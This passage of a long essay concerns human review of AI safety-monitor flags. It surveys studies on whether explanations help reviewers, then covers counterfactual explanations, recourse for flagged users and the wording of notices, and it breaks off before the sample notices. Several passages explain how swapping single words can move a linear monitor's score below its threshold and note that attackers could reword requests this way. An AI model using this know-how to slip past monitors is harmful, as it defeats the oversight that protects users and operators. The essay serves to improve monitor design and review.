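The largest recent trial on security alerts, Microsoft's *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), tested an AI agent that sorts emails employees have reported as suspicious. Each of the 167 security analysts judged 25 real emails. A control group saw them in random order with no AI. An "aware" group saw the agent's verdict, short written rationale and usual error rates, with the emails it called malicious at the front of the queue. A "blind" group got the same order without knowing that an AI had chosen it.

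With the agent, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, assuming they read only those the agent called malicious. Comparing the aware and blind groups shows that about 83% of the gain came from not having to read the other emails, and 17% from the verdicts and rationales. A monitor's reviewers already have the larger benefit, because they see only flagged conversations.

The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono planted two in each queue. One was a harmless email presented as if the agent had called it malicious. Aware analysts agreed with this verdict 54% of the time, while the control group, who saw no verdict, called the same kind of email malicious 48% of the time. Bono concludes that analysts don't rubber-stamp the agent's malicious verdicts. That may be true, but each analyst saw only one such email, so the data would also fit a true increase of 20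 points. The other planted mistake was a malicious email presented as if the agent had called it safe, with a rationale for that verdict. The control group missed 17% of these and the aware group 46%. If a second model drafts a note for the reviewer explaining why a flag is probably harmless, that note may be the information on the screen most likely to make the reviewer miss a real problem.

Bono's aware group got verdicts and rationales together, so the trial can't show what the rationales added. Two earlier studies of fraud analysts can separate the effect of reasons from that of scores. Their reasons had the same form as a linear monitor's, listing the six features that contributed most to the score, coloured by whether each raised or lowered it. Three professional analysts at an online retailer reviewed purchases that a fraud model had scored in its uncertain middle range.

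The first study, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021), used a sample in which half the purchases were fraudulent. The analysts were right 62% of the time with the purchase data alone. When they also saw the model's score, their accuracy fell to 51%, about the same as chance. When they saw the contributions to the score as well, their accuracy was between 57% and 60%, depending on the method that produced the contributions. The improvement over the score alone wasn't statistically significant.

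Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the experiment with the same three analysts under conditions closer to their job. They used the real fraud rate of 15%, let the analysts pass difficult purchases to a senior colleague, and weighted each mistake by what it would cost the retailer. They also added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase. Each display covered 500 purchases.

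| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost to mistakes | Seconds per decision | Fraud caught | Honest purchases blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data only | 9.5% | 79 | 49% | 19% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51 | 49% | 12% |
| Data, score and real contributions (three methods) | 9.7–11.6% | 58–67 | 38–41% | 8–12% |
| Data, score and random features | 9.0% | 56 | 39% | 10% |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62 | 30% | 10% |

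The analysts worked much faster with the score. Adding the real contributions slowed them down and did not significantly improve their decisions, and random features did about as well as the real ones. Yet the analysts felt better informed with the real contributions, and were sure of 27% to 36% of their decisions, compared with 24% with the score alone.

The fall in fraud caught, from 49% to about 40%, would be the most worrying result for a safety monitor if it is real. Amarasinghe and colleagues found that the drop was not statistically significant, but each display covered only about 75 fraudulent purchases, too few to confirm a drop of that size. The analysts also saw the data first, then the scores, then the explanations, so their performance may have changed with practice. The study is therefore good evidence that contributions didn't help much, but weak evidence about whether they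 did harm.

The score itself also had opposite effects in the two studies, lowering accuracy in the first, where half the purchases were fraudulent, and raising it in the second, which used the real fraud rate. The 8% rate in a monitor's queue is far closer to the second study's rate, so that study's results deserve more weight here.

### Why reasons seldom expose a wrong flag

People often argue that explanations help catch a model's mistakes, because a reviewer who sees a silly reason will overrule the flag. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this on 457 hospital clinicians. The clinicians read short case histories and looked at chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure, then judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease each were to be the cause. Some cases came with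 predictions from an ordinary model, and others from a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap of the parts of the X-ray that the model had used.

Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them. The loss was 2.3 points smaller with heatmaps, but the 95% confidence interval, from −2.7 to 7.2, is compatible with no effect.

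The heatmaps displayed the bias openly. One model rated patients of 80 or older as likely to have pneumonia. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, well outside the lungs, and some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia. Jabbour comments there that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it implies. A reviewer who reads "security vocabulary" as the main reason for a flag is in a similar position, because it is on the right subject and looks like a reason, but is weak grounds for suspecting anyone.

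Written explanations also failed to help people catch a model's mistakes in newer work. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), they raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but people overrode wrong advice less often with explanations (37.7% of the time) than without them (40.0%). In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), showing people a model's two most likely answers made them more accurate on questions the model had got right, but not significantly more accurate on those it had got wrong.

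Reviewers can also accept many doubtful flags. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five reviewers checking AI-generated video adverts accepted 75% of an AI judge's findings that a product looked wrong, but only 46% of those findings matched labels from people who hadn't seen the judge's findings. The reviewers may have relied too much on the judge, or the judge may have pointed out real faults that the unaided labellers missed. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and neither could an operator who only counted how often reviewers agreed with the monitor.

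In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that people accept wrong advice because checking it takes too much work for what they gain. If so, an explanation should reduce over-reliance only when it makes checking much easier than doing the whole task. They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. An AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. For some participants, it also highlighted its path through the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

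The highlighted path made no clear difference on small and medium mazes, but it reduced over-reliance on the largest, 50 squares by 50, because following a line is far easier than solving a maze that big. Writing the same path out in words ("left, up, right") did not reduce over-reliance compared with giving no explanation. In the version that made errors easiest to spot, the line turned blue where it crossed a wall. Nobody who saw this version accepted a wrong answer, though that was only 15 people. Paying 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer also reduced over-reliance.

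This theory fits the other results well. A fraud analyst who gets a list of six contributions still has to examine the purchase, and must also read the list. The theory also suggests where a monitor's reasons might help. The student's question about the Equifax breach takes seconds to read, so no explanation can save much time. An AI agent's record of several hundred tool calls could take an hour to read, and a link to the one step that raised the score would make checking much faster.

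But explanations help more with checking a maze answer than with checking a flagged conversation, because a path that goes through a wall proves the answer wrong. A list of contributions can describe the monitor's score perfectly whether or not the conversation is harmful, as with the harassment report that quotes abuse. A reason makes a flag easier to check only if it leads the reviewer to evidence that settles whether the conversation is harmful. The tests of faithfulness in the previous section don't measure this, so they can't replace tests with reviewers.

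### What to put on the reviewer's screen

The simplest display, which shows the conversation with the monitor's score and error rate, is hard to improve on. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) reports that a meta-analysis found no significant difference between decisions people made with AI advice alone and those they made with explanations added. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* describes an earlier experiment in which explanations made people accept an AI's recommendations more often, whether the recommendations were right or wrong. Teams did no better with explanations than with only the AI's answer and confidence.

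The student's flag had a score equivalent to a probability of 0.73, which a reviewer could easily misread as a 73% chance of harm. Developers often train probes on collections where harmful examples are as common as harmless ones, so in real traffic, where harm is rarer, the true chance could be a few per cent. It would be better to show what percentage of past flags with a similar score were right. Bono's aware group got figures of this kind, showing the percentage of the agent's verdicts that are correct.

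Of these kinds of reasons, contributions have the weakest support. The fraud studies are the only close test, and the analysts in them decided more slowly and no better. In interviews afterwards, they told Amarasinghe and colleagues that the list drew their attention to parts of the purchase, but they wanted context, such as how the highlighted features fitted with past decisions.

The evidence for highlighting text is better, at least for speed. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) had 25 professional moderators at Snapchat judge 2,400 posts each. The moderators saw a third of the posts with no explanation, a third with the general policy rule the post supposedly broke, and a third with the offending words marked and labelled, for instance as the target or as a dehumanising comparison. The general rule made no difference to speed, and 12% of the moderators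 said they ignored it completely. Marking the words saved 1.34 seconds per post out of about 18, or 7.4%, with no change in accuracy. Accuracy also did not fall on posts where the researchers had planted a harmless text or a wrong explanation.

Saving 1.34 seconds on each of the example's 1,090 flags comes to about 24 minutes. The saving might be larger for long conversations, where finding the passage takes longer, but Calabrese and colleagues didn't test those. People made the marks in their study because the best available model was too inaccurate, and about 90% of the posts were hateful. A monitor's marks will be less accurate, and most will be on harmless conversations. Even an accurate highlight can mislead. If the monitor marks "exploit the flaw" and the reviewer doesn't scroll up to the practice exam the student pasted, the reviewer misses the one thing that would have cleared the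 flag.

The fraud analysts seemed to be asking for similar past cases with their outcomes. In the nearest experiment, *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) compared examples with lists of features. With examples, people were better at correcting their own mistakes when the advice was right, but worse at sticking to their own correct judgement when it was wrong. That is a poor tradeoff for a monitor, since 92% of the flags in the queue are wrong. An operator who wants to try examples could always show the most similar upheld flag next to the most similar dismissed one, so that the examples don't all support the same decision, though nobody seems to have tested this.

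A rationale written by a language model is probably the most tempting display to give the reviewer, because it is easy to produce and pleasant to read. But its fluency can make it seem more accurate than it is. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) summarises studies in which people took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an output was accurate. The rationale may also have little to do with the monitor's score, since a different model wrote it.

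*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) reports the most favourable results for giving security analysts more explanation. Its 24 participants, half analysts and half graduate students, judged simulated alerts. They were right 65% of the time with a confidence display, 71% with a written rationale, 78% with statements of what would have changed the verdict, and 82% with a confidence bar and a rationale they could open. But each person judged only four alerts per display, and no group went without an explanation, so the study can't show that any display was better than none. Rajhans also observed that novices sometimes accepted the written rationales uncritically.

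Another option is to give reviewers evidence without an argument. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) had people check facts in sentences written by an AI model, with nine kinds of help from a separate AI assistant or with none. They focused on 280 sentences about which the assistant was unsure, much as a company might send only uncertain cases to humans. Web search results with quoted passages were the only display that significantly raised accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. They helped when the assistant's own verdict was right (79.3% against 71.3% with no help) and did not reduce accuracy when it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5%). Raters who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict did better still on the sentences it had got right, at around 85%, but significantly worse than unaided raters on those it had got wrong.

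For the student's flag, the equivalent evidence might be the passage in question, the pasted exam page, and the fact that the Struts flaw has been public since 2017. Security teams have started to build tools that gather this kind of evidence. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes one that collects evidence from several systems and drafts a report, but leaves the decision to the analyst. Analysts are willing to use it, but that doesn't show that they decide better with it.

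A monitor's reviewers can't quite reproduce the conditions in which evidence worked, because they know the monitor flagged every conversation in their queue. An operator could reduce this problem by mixing in some conversations that the monitor didn't flag. Those that scored just below the threshold would be best, since reviewers could quickly tell that most of the others were harmless. This would take extra reviewing time.

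On current evidence, a sensible default is to show reviewers the full conversation with the relevant passages marked, the supporting facts, and the track record of similar flags. A button can show how much each input contributed to the flag, for anyone who wants that detail. Most of this evidence comes from related tasks, so a team that relies on its reviewers should test the display with them.

### A trial a team could run

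Twenty reviewers could do this in a little over one working day each. The team needs 500 flagged conversations with known answers, 40 harmful and 460 harmless, which keeps the share of right flags at 8%. The harmless ones, which serve as the planted wrong flags, can come from the monitor's own past mistakes, so their stated reasons are genuine. Teams will have plenty of these, but real harmful conversations are scarcer, and the company's own testers may have to write some. Experts should decide the right answer for each conversation without seeing the monitor's score or reasons, because those could bias their answers.

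Every reviewer works through four blocks of 125 flags, with a different display for each block:

- the conversation and the track record of similar flags, with no explanation;
- the same, with contributions;
- the same, with marked passages;
- the same, with shuffled contributions, in which the names and numbers no longer belong together.

The shuffled list tests whether reviewers use the content of the reasons or just respond to having some. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* did this with doctors setting insulin doses. The researchers shuffled the pairs of features and contributions, had experts check that no result happened to make medical sense, and didn't tell the doctors. A monitor's reviewers shouldn't know in advance either. The team should tell them afterwards, and no decision in the trial should affect a real account.

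The team should rotate both the order of the displays and the block that goes with each, as Calabrese and colleagues did. This mattered because every moderator who was slower with the marked words had seen that display first, while still getting used to the posts.

Each display then gets 200 judgements on harmful conversations and 2,300 on harmless ones. If the true share of right flags upheld fell from 90% to 80%, a trial of this size would detect the fall about four times in five. It would also usually detect a rise from 90% to 93% in wrong flags dismissed. These figures assume that the judgements are independent, but they aren't quite, because some reviewers are stricter than others and some conversations are harder. The analysis has to allow for both, and a cautious team would recruit more people. The team shouldn't save time by making harmful cases more common, since that changes how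 people judge. A team with three reviewers would need over 3,000 judgements from each of them, which helps explain why the fraud studies left so much unsettled.

For every flag, the team records the decision, the time it took and how sure the reviewer was. Before seeing the results, the team should also decide how much worse it is to miss a harmful case than to act against a harmless user, because otherwise it could choose a ratio that justifies either display. Suppose that, scaled up to the queue of 1,090, reviewers with no explanation uphold 81 correct flags and 50 wrong ones, while reviewers with marked passages uphold 76 and 30. With the marks, reviewers act against 20 fewer harmless users but miss five more harmful cases. That is an improvement only if missing a harmful case is less than four times as bad as acting against a harmless user.

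If reviewers make the same decisions with the real and shuffled contributions, they are learning nothing from the list, and the team can drop it. If the real contributions lead reviewers to uphold more correct flags and more incorrect ones, they are persuading reviewers without helping them tell the two apart.

The trial's result may change as reviewers gain practice. When Jain and colleagues returned to their pool of raters, who had more practice by then, the raters were more accurate without help than before. The search results and quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the display with the assistant's reasoning, verdict and confidence now lowered accuracy. Reviewers who handle flags every day will gain practice much faster than those raters did, so the team should repeat the trial after a few months and whenever it retrains the monitor.

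## Working out what would have changed the result

When a reviewer upholds a flag, the flagged person may want to know what change would have let the message through. A counterfactual explanation tells them this, which a list of contributions doesn't. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) recommended giving one with every automated decision, favourable or not, in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. In their example, a lender refuses someone who earns £30,000 a year and tells them it would have made the loan if they had earned £45,000. The applicant can use that information without knowing how the lender's model works.

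### Searching for the nearest case that passes

Software finds such a statement by searching for an altered case, x′, that gets the desired score while staying as close as possible to the real case, x. Wachter and colleagues' method minimises this quantity:

λ × (score of x′ − target score)² + distance between x and x′

The first term grows as x′ gets further from the target, and the second grows as x′ gets further from the real case. The software increases λ until x′ is close enough to the target. Training a model is similar, but it adjusts the weights to fit the data, while this search keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the case.

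The answer depends heavily on how the software measures distance, because there is no natural way to compare a change in pounds with a change in years. As a first choice, Wachter and colleagues suggest:

distance = sum over all features of |xₖ − x′ₖ| ÷ MADₖ

MAD is the median absolute deviation, which measures how far a feature typically lies from its median. Dividing by it makes a £1,000 change in income count for little if incomes vary widely. Adding up absolute differences instead of squared ones tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

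They demonstrated the effect on a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. One student had a grade average of 2.7, an exam score of 18.3 and a below-average prediction. Using the same network and student each time, they calculated what would have made the prediction average under three measures of distance. Plain squared distance gave an exam score of 20.6 and a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally stops at 4. Squared distance adjusted for how much each feature varies gave an exam score of 34.1 and a grade average of 2.9. The formula above gave an exam score of 34.9 and no change in grades.

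The formula also treats the features as independent, as if someone could change one without affecting the rest. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge this and defend the assumption for one purpose, helping people check their records for mistakes. A clerk who mistypes an income doesn't also alter the applicant's age. The assumption is much less safe for someone who plans to act on the explanation.

### The arithmetic for a linear monitor

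A linear monitor needs no search. If s is the score and t is the threshold, the score has to fall by s − t, and two formulas give the change required:

change needed in feature j alone = (s − t) ÷ |wⱼ|

smallest overall change = (s − t) ÷ ‖w‖, in the direction −w

Here ‖w‖ is the length of the list of weights, the square root of the sum of their squares. Moving in the direction −w changes every feature at once, each in proportion to its weight and in the direction that lowers the score.

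The invented conversation with three named concepts scored 2.2 against a threshold of 1.5, so its score has to fall by 0.7. Suppose the three concepts have MADs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 across allowed security conversations.

| Concept (weight) | Contribution compared with typical case | Fall needed in this concept alone | Value after the fall | Value in typical allowed case | Fall needed, in MADs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
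| Exploit code (2.0) | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| Direct instructions (1.5) | 1.05 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Security vocabulary (0.5) | 0.05 | 1.40 | 0.60 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

Direct instructions are the main reason for the flag, but the smallest change that would clear it is in exploit code. Both results are correct because a contribution depends on the weight and on how unusual the conversation is, while the change needed depends only on the weight and on how far the score is above the threshold.

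The concept with the largest weight therefore needs the smallest change in every conversation the monitor flags. Measuring the change in MADs puts direct instructions first in this example, but it has the same drawback, because the concept with the largest product of weight and MAD always comes first. An operator who sent each flagged person the nearest counterfactual would send nearly all of them the same one. There would be exceptions because a concept's activation can't fall below zero, so if a conversation contains hardly any exploit code, a different concept has to change.

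The nearest counterfactual may also describe an odd conversation. With exploit code at 0.55, the conversation would contain less code than the security conversations the monitor normally allows. A version with direct instructions at 0.53 is more plausible, because it would still contain more instructions than those conversations do.

The smallest overall change that would have changed the result lowers exploit code by about 0.22, direct instructions by 0.16 and vocabulary by 0.05, a total distance of 0.27. This is useless as advice, because nobody can write a message with slightly less of each feature. But the distance measures how narrowly the monitor flagged the case, which could help an operator decide which flags to recheck.

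The same formula makes tiny changes to thousands of unnamed numbers when applied to a probe's raw activations, and there may be no text that produces the changed activations. Wachter and colleagues describe the equivalent problem with images, where changes too small for people to notice can make a classifier give a completely different label, apparently because the altered image is slightly unlike any real one. They conclude that a counterfactual has to come from a "possible world" as well as a close one. Text is probably no easier for the method than images, which they conclude are too structured for it to handle reliably yet.

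### Finding a change that someone could type

Because people can change what they write but can't set a concept's activation to 0.53, an engineer looking for a counterfactual they could use has to rewrite the message and score it again, as when testing a stated reason. Wachter and colleagues mention an early method of this kind, by David Martens and Foster Provost, which removed words from web pages until a classifier no longer labelled them "adult". That method couldn't easily be extended to adding words, which is a serious limit for a safety monitor because harmless users naturally respond to a flag by adding context.

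A language model can now write the variants, and the engineer can discard any that read unnaturally. Suppose the engineer does this for the student's question about the Equifax breach, which scored 1.0 against a threshold of 0.5, and gets these invented scores:

| Version | Score | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| How did the attackers behind the 2017 Equifax breach exploit the flaw in Apache Struts? | 1.0 | Yes |
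| The same, after "I'm studying for a security certification." | 0.8 | Yes |
| The same as the first, with "use" instead of "exploit" | 0.4 | No |
| Why did the flaw in Apache Struts make the 2017 Equifax breach possible? | 0.2 | No |
| How much did the 2017 breach cost Equifax? | −1.3 | No |

The third version changes the fewest words, so the counterfactual explanation is that the monitor would have allowed the question if the student had written "use" instead of "exploit". This explanation is true and precise, and the student could act on it in seconds. It also suggests that the request itself was not the problem, because both versions ask for the same thing. The last version also avoids the flag, but only because it asks about something else.

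The number of changed words is a poor measure of how much a request has changed. Replacing "my server" with "my neighbour's server" changes one word and may turn a harmless request into a criminal one, whereas a paraphrase can change every word without changing the request. The engineer has to sort the rewrites that changed the result by whether they still ask for the same thing. Those that do show how the monitor depends on wording, which is useful to its developers and also to anyone trying to evade it. The rest show what kind of request the monitor would not flag.

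If none of the rewrites an engineer tries clears the flag, the engineer still can't be sure that none would, because there are always more to try. With a linear credit model and a fixed list of features, software can determine whether any change to those features would reverse the decision.

### What a refused applicant can change

An applicant can't act on a counterfactual that requires being younger, even if it is true. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore restrict the search to permitted changes. Age and marital status stay fixed, an applicant can gain a doctorate but not lose one, and the number of credit cards has to be a whole number. Their software finds the easiest permitted change that leads to approval, or proves that none exists. In their experiments this took less than a tenth of a second per person. The software repeats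 the search with different features to build a list of alternatives, called a flipset. For example, one invented applicant could go from five credit cards to three, or reduce a debt of $3,250 to $1,000.

If an applicant could change even one feature without limit, a linear model would always leave them a way to get approved, because they could change that feature by (s − t) ÷ |wⱼ|. Real features have limits, so some people have no way to get approved. In one of Ustun and colleagues' credit datasets, the obstacle was a feature that recorded whether someone had ever defaulted. They point out that a lender could record recent defaults instead, which would let people recover. A stricter threshold or a training setting that barely affects accuracy can also remove someone's last way to get approved.

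The training data also affects how hard it is to change a result. Ustun and colleagues trained one model on a full set of borrowers and another on the same set without anyone under 35. They measured the difficulty of each route to approval by how many percentiles an applicant would have to move in at least one feature. For the median refused young adult, this was 14 percentiles with the first model and 66 with the second. If a monitor is trained on few harmless conversations from a profession, people in that profession may find it similarly hard to avoid flags. Under Fable 5's original biology safeguards, a biologist could do little except ask about another subject.

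Cheon, Friedler and Ustun (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, ask whether the reasons lenders typically give point to any route at all. A feature's responsiveness score is the share of the permitted changes to that feature, made on its own, that would lead to approval:

responsiveness of feature j = permitted changes to j that lead to approval ÷ all permitted changes to j

In one small example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor is refused. Cutting the loans to two or to none would lead to approval, but cutting them to one would not, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor always works and scores 1. Age can't be changed and scores 0.

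They then trained models on three public lending datasets and explained each refusal by listing the four features that SHAP or LIME ranked highest. These are the results for logistic regression, which is a linear score passed through a sigmoid:

| Dataset | Refused applicants who could succeed by changing one feature | Only by changing several | Not at all | SHAP lists with no feature that works alone | LIME lists with no feature that works alone |
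|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO (5,842 people) | 41.0% | 36.8% | 22.2% | 77.3% | 92.7% |
| German credit (1,000) | 74.2% | 18.3% | 7.4% | 100.0% | 91.7% |
| Give Me Some Credit (120,268) | 72.4% | 12.0% | 15.6% | 46.8% | 65.5% |

The FICO figures make the methods look slightly worse than they are, because only 41.0% of refused applicants had any single feature that would work. Even a perfect method would have left 59.0% of the lists without one. SHAP named a feature that worked for 22.7% of refused applicants, or just over half of those it could have helped. LIME did so for fewer than one in five. This doesn't explain the German results, where three quarters of refused applicants had a feature that worked and SHAP never listed it. Leaving out features that nobody can change helped only a little on the FICO data, where 70.3% of SHAP's lists still named nothing that worked.

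The problem arose with a linear model, so model complexity didn't cause it, and more exact contributions wouldn't solve it. A contribution measures how far an applicant is from a reference group on a feature, but whether a change works depends on how far this applicant can move the feature and whether that covers the whole shortfall. A feature can account for most of a refusal even when the applicant has no room to improve it.

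The exact percentages may be unreliable. Cheon and colleagues converted the features into a few fixed levels, which may understate what one large change could do. But they ruled out only changes that are impossible for everyone, and real applicants face further limits.

In a separate test with a more complex model and unconverted features, they found that a bare list could lead some applicants to change a feature in the wrong direction or by the wrong amount. One applicant was using 99% of the available credit and would have been approved at 66%, but not at 55%. For another, with a monthly income of $4,100, the only income change that would have led to approval was a drop of at least $581. A linear monitor's score can also reverse direction like this as the text changes, even though a linear score can't do so as a feature changes.

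Cheon and colleagues propose listing only the features a person could change to get a different result, and withholding the usual list from people who have no such features. This would avoid false hope, but a US lender would still have to give everyone the principal reasons, including any that nobody can change.

### What the advice takes for granted

Even a counterfactual that names a changeable feature can be bad advice. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) identifies four assumptions behind such explanations, and each also causes problems for a monitor.

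Telling someone what would have changed a result assumes that a change in a feature corresponds to something a person can do. Suppose a lender tells an applicant to earn $5,000 more. Taking a better-paid job would raise the applicant's income but reset their length of employment, so the lender might refuse again. Waiting for a raise would increase both, so a raise of less than $5,000 might be enough. Rewriting a flagged message also changes several concepts at once. Barocas and colleagues treat gaming as a special case of this mismatch between features and actions, in which a person changes the feature without doing what the decision maker had in mind.

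Explanations also assume that the spread of the data shows which changes are comparable. In one lender's data, a year in a job might be equivalent to $5,000 of income, and in another's to $10,000, so the two could give the same applicant different advice. The applicant cares about the effort each change takes, which varies from person to person. The student can easily drop the word "exploit", but a penetration tester needs the exploit code because their job is to run it.

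The explanation leaves out the person's other goals, which may conflict with the change it suggests. Someone moving to a job with better health insurance won't stay in their current job to improve a credit score. A user who removes the technical detail from a security question may get past the monitor but receive an answer too vague to use.

Finally, the advice assumes that the model is stable, that moving in the recommended direction always helps, and that there are only two possible outcomes. Lenders retrain their models, sometimes because borrowers have changed their behaviour in response to earlier explanations. Barocas and colleagues report that Wachter and colleagues wanted the law to treat a counterfactual as a promise that the lender would have to keep even if its model had changed. A monitor's operator could hardly promise to keep accepting a particular wording, since it may have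 retrained the monitor because of attackers. There can also be more than two outcomes. An applicant may learn how to get a loan but not how to get one at a low interest rate, and a Claude user may learn how to avoid a block but still get a reply from a weaker model.

Many counterfactuals are true of any one decision, so whoever selects which ones to give has considerable power. A lender could choose the one that leads to its most profitable loan. Even well-meant explanations can mislead if they favour the easiest changes, because they may hide that a refusal depended largely on something like race and leave applicants believing they controlled the result. Similarly, a user whose account OpenAI has assessed as higher risk might get advice about wording and never learn that the account's status mattered. Principal reasons are better in this respect, because they are chosen without regard to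 how easy they are to change.

### Whether a flagged person should have a way through

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) make the best-known moral argument for recourse in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*. People make plans in which each step depends on the one before. Someone may need a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a job, and the job to support a family, so a refusal at the start upsets everything that follows. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano define recourse as being able to get such decisions reversed and knowing that one can.

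They draw on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of a robust good, which provides a benefit across many possible situations, not just the actual one. A friend, for example, is someone who would still take your side if things went badly. Recourse is valuable in the same way, because people who know they could correct a bad decision can plan ahead and trust the system even if nothing ever goes wrong. For readers who base ethics on dignity instead of consequences, they add that respecting people means treating them as able to choose and pursue their own goals, which requires rules those people can understand.

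Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022), in *From Explanation to Recommendation*, reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They treat recourse as a recommendation and use the capability approach to judge it by the real options people have. By that standard, a flipset whose only item the applicant can't afford offers very little.

Both arguments fit lending well because the lender usually wants the applicant to succeed. But as Ustun and colleagues point out, an applicant may follow advice that improves the model's prediction but not their ability to repay, and then get a loan on which they are likely to default. The advice benefits both sides only when it also makes the applicant more likely to repay.

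For a safety monitor, the real outcome is whether the answer would help someone do harm. If an attacker rewords a request for working malware until it passes, the monitor's prediction has changed, but the answer would still help them do harm. Giving up would change the outcome, but the attacker doesn't need a counterfactual for that. The operator therefore has little useful advice to give someone whose request is harmful, except perhaps a person who would be content with a general description and didn't realise that step-by-step instructions weren't allowed.

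The student's request was harmless, so the student would benefit from learning to write "use" instead of "exploit". But the same substitution might work for an attacker, and it leaves the student to work around the monitor's mistake. Cheon and colleagues suggest that responsiveness scores could test how well a content moderation model resists manipulation. A high score is good in a credit model, because applicants want it to respond to changes they can make, but a monitor is defective if swapping in a synonym changes its result.

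Venkatasubramanian and Alfano consider manipulation too. They distinguish it from legitimate recourse by asking whether the feature someone changes ought to matter to the decision. Most systems rely on proxies for what they are meant to measure, and if people can exploit the gap too easily, the system itself may not be valid. Since wording is a loose proxy for harm, their argument gives a monitor's operator some reason to improve the monitor but no reason to tell people which words to change.

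Much of the argument still applies, though. It depends on systems being fallible, and monitors clearly are. Losing an account halfway through a course or a contract disrupts plans just as a refused loan does. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano also count an appeal against a decision based on faulty information as "recourse", and such an appeal doesn't require the person to change anything. A harmless user therefore has a strong claim to a dependable way to get a wrong flag reversed, but it doesn't have to be a list of edits.

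Operators can also offer flagged users ways to change the result that are harder to abuse than a change of wording. Ustun and colleagues discuss models that predict reoffending, which, like safety monitors, are meant to prevent an act. They argue that defendants should be able to change the prediction by clearing their criminal history, so that nobody is classed as a risk because of age alone. An account restriction that ends after a period without risky activity follows the same principle, and OpenAI's extra checks seem to work roughly like this. A verification programme gives the operator evidence about who is asking and why. Months of harmless use or a convincing professional identity are much harder for an attacker to produce than a reworded request. These requirements can be hard for harmless people to meet too, and a student with no employer to vouch for them may only be able to appeal.

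## Writing the notice and deciding how much to disclose

A user whose harmless message was flagged shouldn't have to reword it, but to get the flag reversed they need to know what they are disputing, and they depend on the operator's notice to tell them. The person writing the notice has to decide how to describe the action taken, the rule behind it, the content or period at issue, the reasons, the role of automation and how to object.

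### What goes into a notice

The notice should begin with the action taken, because users can't object to a restriction they don't know about. The writer should state what changed (for example, a blocked reply or a switch to a weaker model), when the change started and when it will end. If it has no fixed end, the writer can give the condition that will end it.

Naming the rule in a notice can be hard because the user may not have broken one. Fable 5's classifiers may block a request from a penetration tester who has broken no rule, and a notice accusing the tester of a violation would then be false. An accurate notice would say that the company blocks this kind of request from everyone it hasn't verified. The tester could also see from that wording that getting verified would help and that an appeal probably wouldn't.

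The notice should identify the conversation, its date and, if possible, the passage at issue, even if that passage came from an attached file or a search result. When a restriction is based on weeks of activity, the notice should instead give the period and the kind of activity, since pointing to one conversation would mislead the user.

Lenders' experience helps most with wording the reasons, which FinRegLab describes as sometimes too general or too technical. "Insufficient account activity" is so general that the applicant can't tell which sort of account it refers to. "Score component PQR below threshold" is precise but means nothing to anyone outside the lender. Some lenders now replace "high credit utilization" with "You are using too much of your available credit". FinRegLab also suggests giving the source and date of the data and a way to reach someone, even where the law doesn't require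 it.

This advice comes more from practitioners' judgement than from experiments. Few lenders seem to test their wording on customers. The official sample reasons are decades old and so general that they can cause confusion and complaints.

The writer of a monitor's notice should give only reasons that have passed testing. If nobody has checked that the "direct instructions" concept responds to instructions, the notice shouldn't mention instructions. If the unnamed remainder is the largest contribution and no person has read the conversation, the writer should admit that the system flagged it for reasons the operator can only partly identify. Few operators would want to send that notice, which is a good reason to have someone read the conversation before acting on the flag.

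The operator should also state whether the monitor acted alone or only selected the conversation for a person to judge. If a person decided, the notice needs to give that person's reasons, just as a lender's notice would need to give an employee's reasons for deciding a borderline application. The notice also needs to tell the recipient where to send an objection, by when, and what evidence could change the result.

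### The same flag in three notices

Suppose the student now pastes exploit code from a practice exam and asks for the commands to run it on a server. This is the conversation from the earlier worked example, which scored 2.2. A reviewer reads it, finds nothing about who owns the server, and turns off help with security topics on the student's account for two weeks. A vague notice might read:

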